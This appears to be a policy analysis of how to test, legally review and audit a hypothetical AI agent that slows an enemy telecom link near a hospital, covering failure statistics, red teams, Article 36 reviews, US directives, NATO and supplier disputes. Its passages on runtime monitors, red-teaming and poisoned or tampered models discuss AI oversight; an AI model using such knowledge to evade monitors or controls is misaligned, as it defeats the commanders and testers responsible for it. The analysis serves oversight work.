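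Testers need to define failure before they begin. For the telecom agent, a run might fail if the agent sends a command to a third machine, or if hospital traffic falls by more than 10 per cent for over a minute. Testers also need to measure how well the agent slows the military traffic, because an agent that does nothing would pass both tests.

The calculation is the same as for the router test. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of *n* independent clean runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, which statisticians call the rule of three.

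| Runs without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Showing that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. At six hours each, these runs would take 750 days on one copy of the network, or 15 days on 50 copies. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. If the testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4,740 runs to support the same claim.

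Testing the agent on fifty copies of one network covers only one design, so a claim about commercial networks in general would need tests on many different designs. Running the agent repeatedly under identical conditions adds even less, because it may do the same thing each time.

Repeated attempts at the test also weaken the result. An agent that fails in 1 in 1,000 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a supplier submits 20 versions with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 per cent. The force should therefore record every version it tested, including those that failed.

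### What an adversary does to the figures

The rule of three assumes that the operation will resemble the tests. An enemy has every reason to make it different.

Suppose the agent fails only under one rare combination of traffic, which occurs in 1 in 10,000 test runs. It has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. An enemy who discovers the combination can create it deliberately and make the agent fail every time.

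More runs of the same kind would do little to solve this. The force can instead use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and looks for ways to make the agent fail. If the team finds nothing in 200 hours, the commander learns roughly how hard the agent is to defeat, but not the probability that the enemy will defeat it. The enemy may also know things about the network that the red team doesn't.

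The American instruction lists more than 20 subjects for testers to consider. Several concern an adversary, including how easily an enemy could detect a tool and its "co-optability", meaning how easily someone could take it over or reuse it without permission. Testers also have to consider collateral damage. Human oversight is not listed separately, but command and control, training and usability all affect it. The instruction sets no pass marks and leaves standards and measures to a guidebook on a restricted website, so outsiders can't tell how many clean runs would be enough.

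### When a change voids the results

A test result depends on the model version, the agent's tools and the network. A new tool may let the agent do something that the old one prevented, and a change in the provider's network may make a previously harmless command harmful.

If the supplier releases a new model after the 3,000 runs, the testers can't add the old runs to the new ones. If they then test the new version with 300 runs and find no failures, they can claim only that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, which is ten times weaker than the earlier claim. Repeating the full test would take 15 days on 50 copies, half of the 30 days in which the Pentagon wants new models in service.

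Testers can avoid some of this work by keeping the most important limits outside the model. If a separate program blocks commands to any machine except the two routers, its test results remain valid when the model changes, as long as the program and its connection to the agent stay the same. The testers would still have to repeat the tests on hospital traffic, because a permitted command can slow that traffic too.

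The Department of War doesn't require a new test after every change. Developers have to report changes, including changes in the target's environment, and recommend whether to test again based on the risk to the mission. The organisation in charge of cyber tools in that part of the armed forces, such as a service's cyber command, then decides. This is reasonable for a small correction, but it depends on somebody noticing that the target's network has changed, and the task force would get no notice of changes made by the enemy's telecom provider.

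A commander can also waive some, but not all, of the tests in an emergency. For operations under Cyber Command's authority, the head of the command decides whether to grant the waiver. The request form lets a commander ask for a waiver of unlimited length, but the service must still complete the missing tests later and report what happened. In the telecom operation, waiving the collateral damage tests would remove the evidence that matters most to the hospital.

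### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds states that have ratified the protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but Pentagon policy still requires legal reviews of new weapons.

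This kind of review concerns the tool in general. Lawyers might ask whether the force can direct the agent at a particular military objective and limit its effects. An agent that copied itself to other machines without limit would probably fail the review because the force couldn't limit its effects. A favourable review wouldn't make the telecom operation lawful, because a lawyer advising the commander would still have to consider these two routers and this hospital.

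An Article 36 review depends on lawyers knowing what the tool will do. They can be fairly sure of this with an artillery shell, which does much the same thing every time, but an AI agent may act differently after retraining or on a network unlike any in its tests. Article 36 does not specify how large a change requires a new review.

One solution is to approve the agent within written limits. The approval might cover one model version, certain types of commercial router and temporary slowdowns, and it would no longer apply if the staff wanted the agent to disable equipment permanently. The lawyers need the test results to set these limits, so the testers and lawyers have to work together long before the agent is finished.

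It is also unclear whether many AI tools count as weapons. A program that maps hospital traffic can't slow anything by itself, but a mistake in the map could lead the commander to approve an unlawful attack. "Means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", but states can disagree about whether it includes software that only gives advice. A state that doesn't regard a temporary slowdown as an attack may argue that the agent that causes it isn't a weapon.

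*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring many targeting tools under legal review, but lawyers could end up reviewing every map and database, with less time for each. A workable compromise might be to review a tool if commanders will rely on it to choose a target or estimate civilian harm, whatever the force calls it.

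Pressure to review quickly is also growing. In October 2026 the Pentagon told its lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The order, which doesn't cover cyber tools, requires a second safety review of a weapon only if a material change creates a new risk. That rule is much harder to apply to an agent whose behaviour may change with each update than to a radio jammer.

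### The American directive leaves out cyberspace

The best-known American rules on autonomous weapons don't apply to the telecom agent. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The first version (Department of Defense, 2012) also included this exclusion.

The excluded tools are therefore exempt from some useful requirements. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon must work against adversaries who adapt to it. It must finish its engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Many such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. They need new approval if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially, and the same list of changes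 would suit a cyber agent very well.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for tighter definitions. No published update has surfaced since the deadline, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it.

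It is therefore unknown whether the exclusion will survive. The memorandum doesn't mention it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still listed it in June. Removing it might change less than critics hope. The 2023 text doesn't require senior approval for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, provided they comply with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. Without the exclusion, an agent that only slowed a router might still not need senior approval, though the 2023 text's general rules on testing and human judgement would apply to it.

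### The rules that still apply

The directive excludes cyber tools, but they are still subject to other rules. The law of war applies to every operation, and two general Pentagon directives, 5000.01 and 2311.01, provide for legal reviews of weapons. The instruction on cyber testing explicitly includes code that uses AI to decide how to cause an attack effect.

| American rule | Tool that maps hospital traffic | Agent that slows the link |
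|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | No, because it is a cyberspace capability |
| Instruction on cyber testing | Unclear if it only advises the staff | Yes |
| Legal review of weapons | Only if the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon | Yes, if it counts as a weapon |
| Rules for buying software | Yes, if the Pentagon buys it through that process | Yes, on the same condition |
| Law of war | Governs how the commander uses it | Governs how the commander uses it |

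The testing instruction also has gaps. It excludes unmodified public software and techniques that rely on a target's own functions. Slowing the link by hand with the router's built-in settings would therefore appear to be exempt, but an agent that chose those settings would be covered. The instruction also lets the National Security Agency test its signals intelligence tools in its own way, so a tool that maps the network for both agencies could be subject to different rules at each.

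A separate manual, 5000.101, covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The cyber instruction lists two other manuals for testers to follow, 5000.96 and 5000.99, but not this one. The AI manual may still apply through the Pentagon's general testing rules. Testers of a cyber agent would benefit from using it either way, because a test designed for ordinary software can miss how a model's behaviour varies.

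The rules for buying software are less complete. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the software acquisition pathway, through which the Pentagon now buys most of its custom software. They imagined a programme to buy an AI system that recommends targets and worked through the documents its managers would have to write. They rated the guidance in five areas as explicit, partial or absent.

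| Area | Rating | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | Where training data came from, how well people labelled them, which version is in use |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if managers also use separate guidance on AI |
| Security and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to its data, model and settings |
| Changes after delivery | Partial | When a decline in performance requires retraining or new approval |
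| Human oversight | Partial | Whether managers must write an oversight plan or pass a review of it |

Lugo and Davis found plenty of official advice on human oversight, but no step in the process that requires anyone to check that an operator can override the system. A programme could therefore reach development without this check. For comparison, they followed an ordinary flight-planning program through the same process and found the guidance generally sufficient, which suggests that the gaps come from demands particular to AI.

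The ratings are one analyst's judgement. They cover only the planning phase of an invented programme, and the documents date from November 2025 or earlier. Real programme managers may fill the gaps themselves.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggests that some Pentagon AI projects do not follow the department's 2021 memo on responsible AI. The GAO asked officials on 10 of the more than 300 projects about the memo. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with its tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to show how common these problems are across all of them. The office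 that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

GAO's Alissa Czyz said the memo is a signal of what the department wants, not an instruction. There is also less guidance than before, because the June memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC criticised the June memorandum for its "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does require AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them.

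### NATO and the European white paper

NATO can't be a party to Additional Protocol I, so its members carry out their own weapon reviews. Almost all of them have ratified the protocol, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, but the United States and Turkey have not. Britain therefore has a duty under Article 36 of the protocol to review a new cyber weapon, while the United States does so under its own policy, which it can change. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews or conduct them in a particular way.

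This matters in a joint operation because NATO members keep control of the offensive cyber capabilities they lend. If Britain offered to slow the telecom link, a NATO commander might receive the effect without seeing how Britain had tested the tool or what its lawyers had concluded. The commander could at least ask for the conditions of the approval, such as which types of router it covers and when it expires.

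The European Defence Agency published its working group's white paper on trustworthy AI in May 2025. Its contributors came from defence ministries, universities and companies such as Airbus and Thales, some of which sell the systems that standards for trustworthy AI would govern. They offered the paper as "food for thought", so it is not binding. It covers the whole life of a system, from buying and testing it to managing later changes. Its recommendations include a European record of AI risks in defence, a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI for military use, and shared requirements for test facilities.

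The paper also recommends a shift towards runtime assurance, which means checking a system both before release and while it runs. In the telecom operation, the monitor that restores the link when hospital traffic falls could serve this purpose. Runtime assurance suits systems that change often, because the monitor can catch a failure that tests before release missed. But the monitor must also be tested, and it can only react once hospital traffic has begun to fall.

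### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces increasingly rely on commercial models, so suppliers may also want a say in how the military uses them. AP reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wanted assurances in its contract that the American armed forces would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

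President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. AP's June account reported the lawsuit but no ruling.

One argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can hold a company's managers to account for military policy. A supplier also knows little about a secret operation. If three suppliers each imposed their own limits, a staff that switched between their models might have to change its plans each time.

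One argument for letting suppliers restrict use is that they usually know their models' weaknesses better than the buyer does. A contract can also limit uses that public rules leave open, such as autonomous cyber tools under Directive 3000.09. Agreeing to "any lawful use" is a lot to ask of a supplier when states still disagree about which cyber operations the law treats as attacks. A company can reasonably decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, just as the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

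The two sides are partly arguing about different powers. If a supplier refuses in advance to support a certain use, the staff have time to find another tool, but a supplier that can switch off a model in the middle of an operation could endanger the transport aircraft. The June memorandum addresses the second power by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

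Government control over model updates also helps with testing, regardless of how the dispute over permitted uses ends. If a supplier updated the model the evening before the telecom operation, the agent would enter the enemy's network running a version that had not been tested for that operation. However, requiring government approval could delay an urgent correction, so the contract should state how quickly the government must test and approve one.

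### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose an ambulance arrives 20 minutes late on the night of the telecom operation and a patient dies. Unless the task force kept the right records, investigators will not be able to tell whether the cause was an old map, the model, an untested change or a risk that the commander knowingly accepted.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, its instructions, tools and filters | Did the tests cover the system that ran that night? |
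| All test results, including failures and waivers | Did anyone know about the weakness? |
| The legal review and its conditions | Was this use within the approval? |
| The data that the system used, with their dates and sources | Did the mistake come from the data? |
| What the staff saw on the screen, and for how long | Could they have noticed the mistake? |
| The approval, with names, time and scope | Who accepted the risk, and what exactly did they accept? |
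| Every action and the traffic measured afterwards | What did the agent do, and what changed? |

American rules cover parts of this list. The Department of War requires commands to store test documents and waivers where authorised reviewers can obtain them. Since September 2026, software teams have also had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers remain accountable for code that an AI system writes. But the software rule applies to development, so it wouldn't preserve a record of what an agent decided during an operation or what the commander saw.

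According to Lugo and Davis, if a release isn't linked to its data and model, investigators of a targeting failure might be unable to tell whether an attacker had exploited the code, poisoned the data or tampered with the model. They would then have trouble deciding who was responsible, and the force couldn't be sure it had fixed the right thing.

Different people may be responsible, depending on what the records show. If the tool marked the hospital's connections as "unknown" and the commander went ahead anyway, the commander accepted that risk. If the tool wrongly cleared the router because an analyst had entered an old map under a new date, the analyst made the error, but the head of the team should explain why nobody checked. If testers had seen the same failure on the range and a senior officer waived further tests, investigators need to question that officer. Several of these people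 may share responsibility.

Investigators should come from outside the chain of people who approved the operation. They need access to secret records and to the original model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. With the same model and data, they can repeat the decision many times. If the model wrongly clears the router in 60 of 100 attempts, the testers should have found the problem. If it does so in only one of 100, even a careful test of 50 runs would have had a 61 per cent chance of missing the error.
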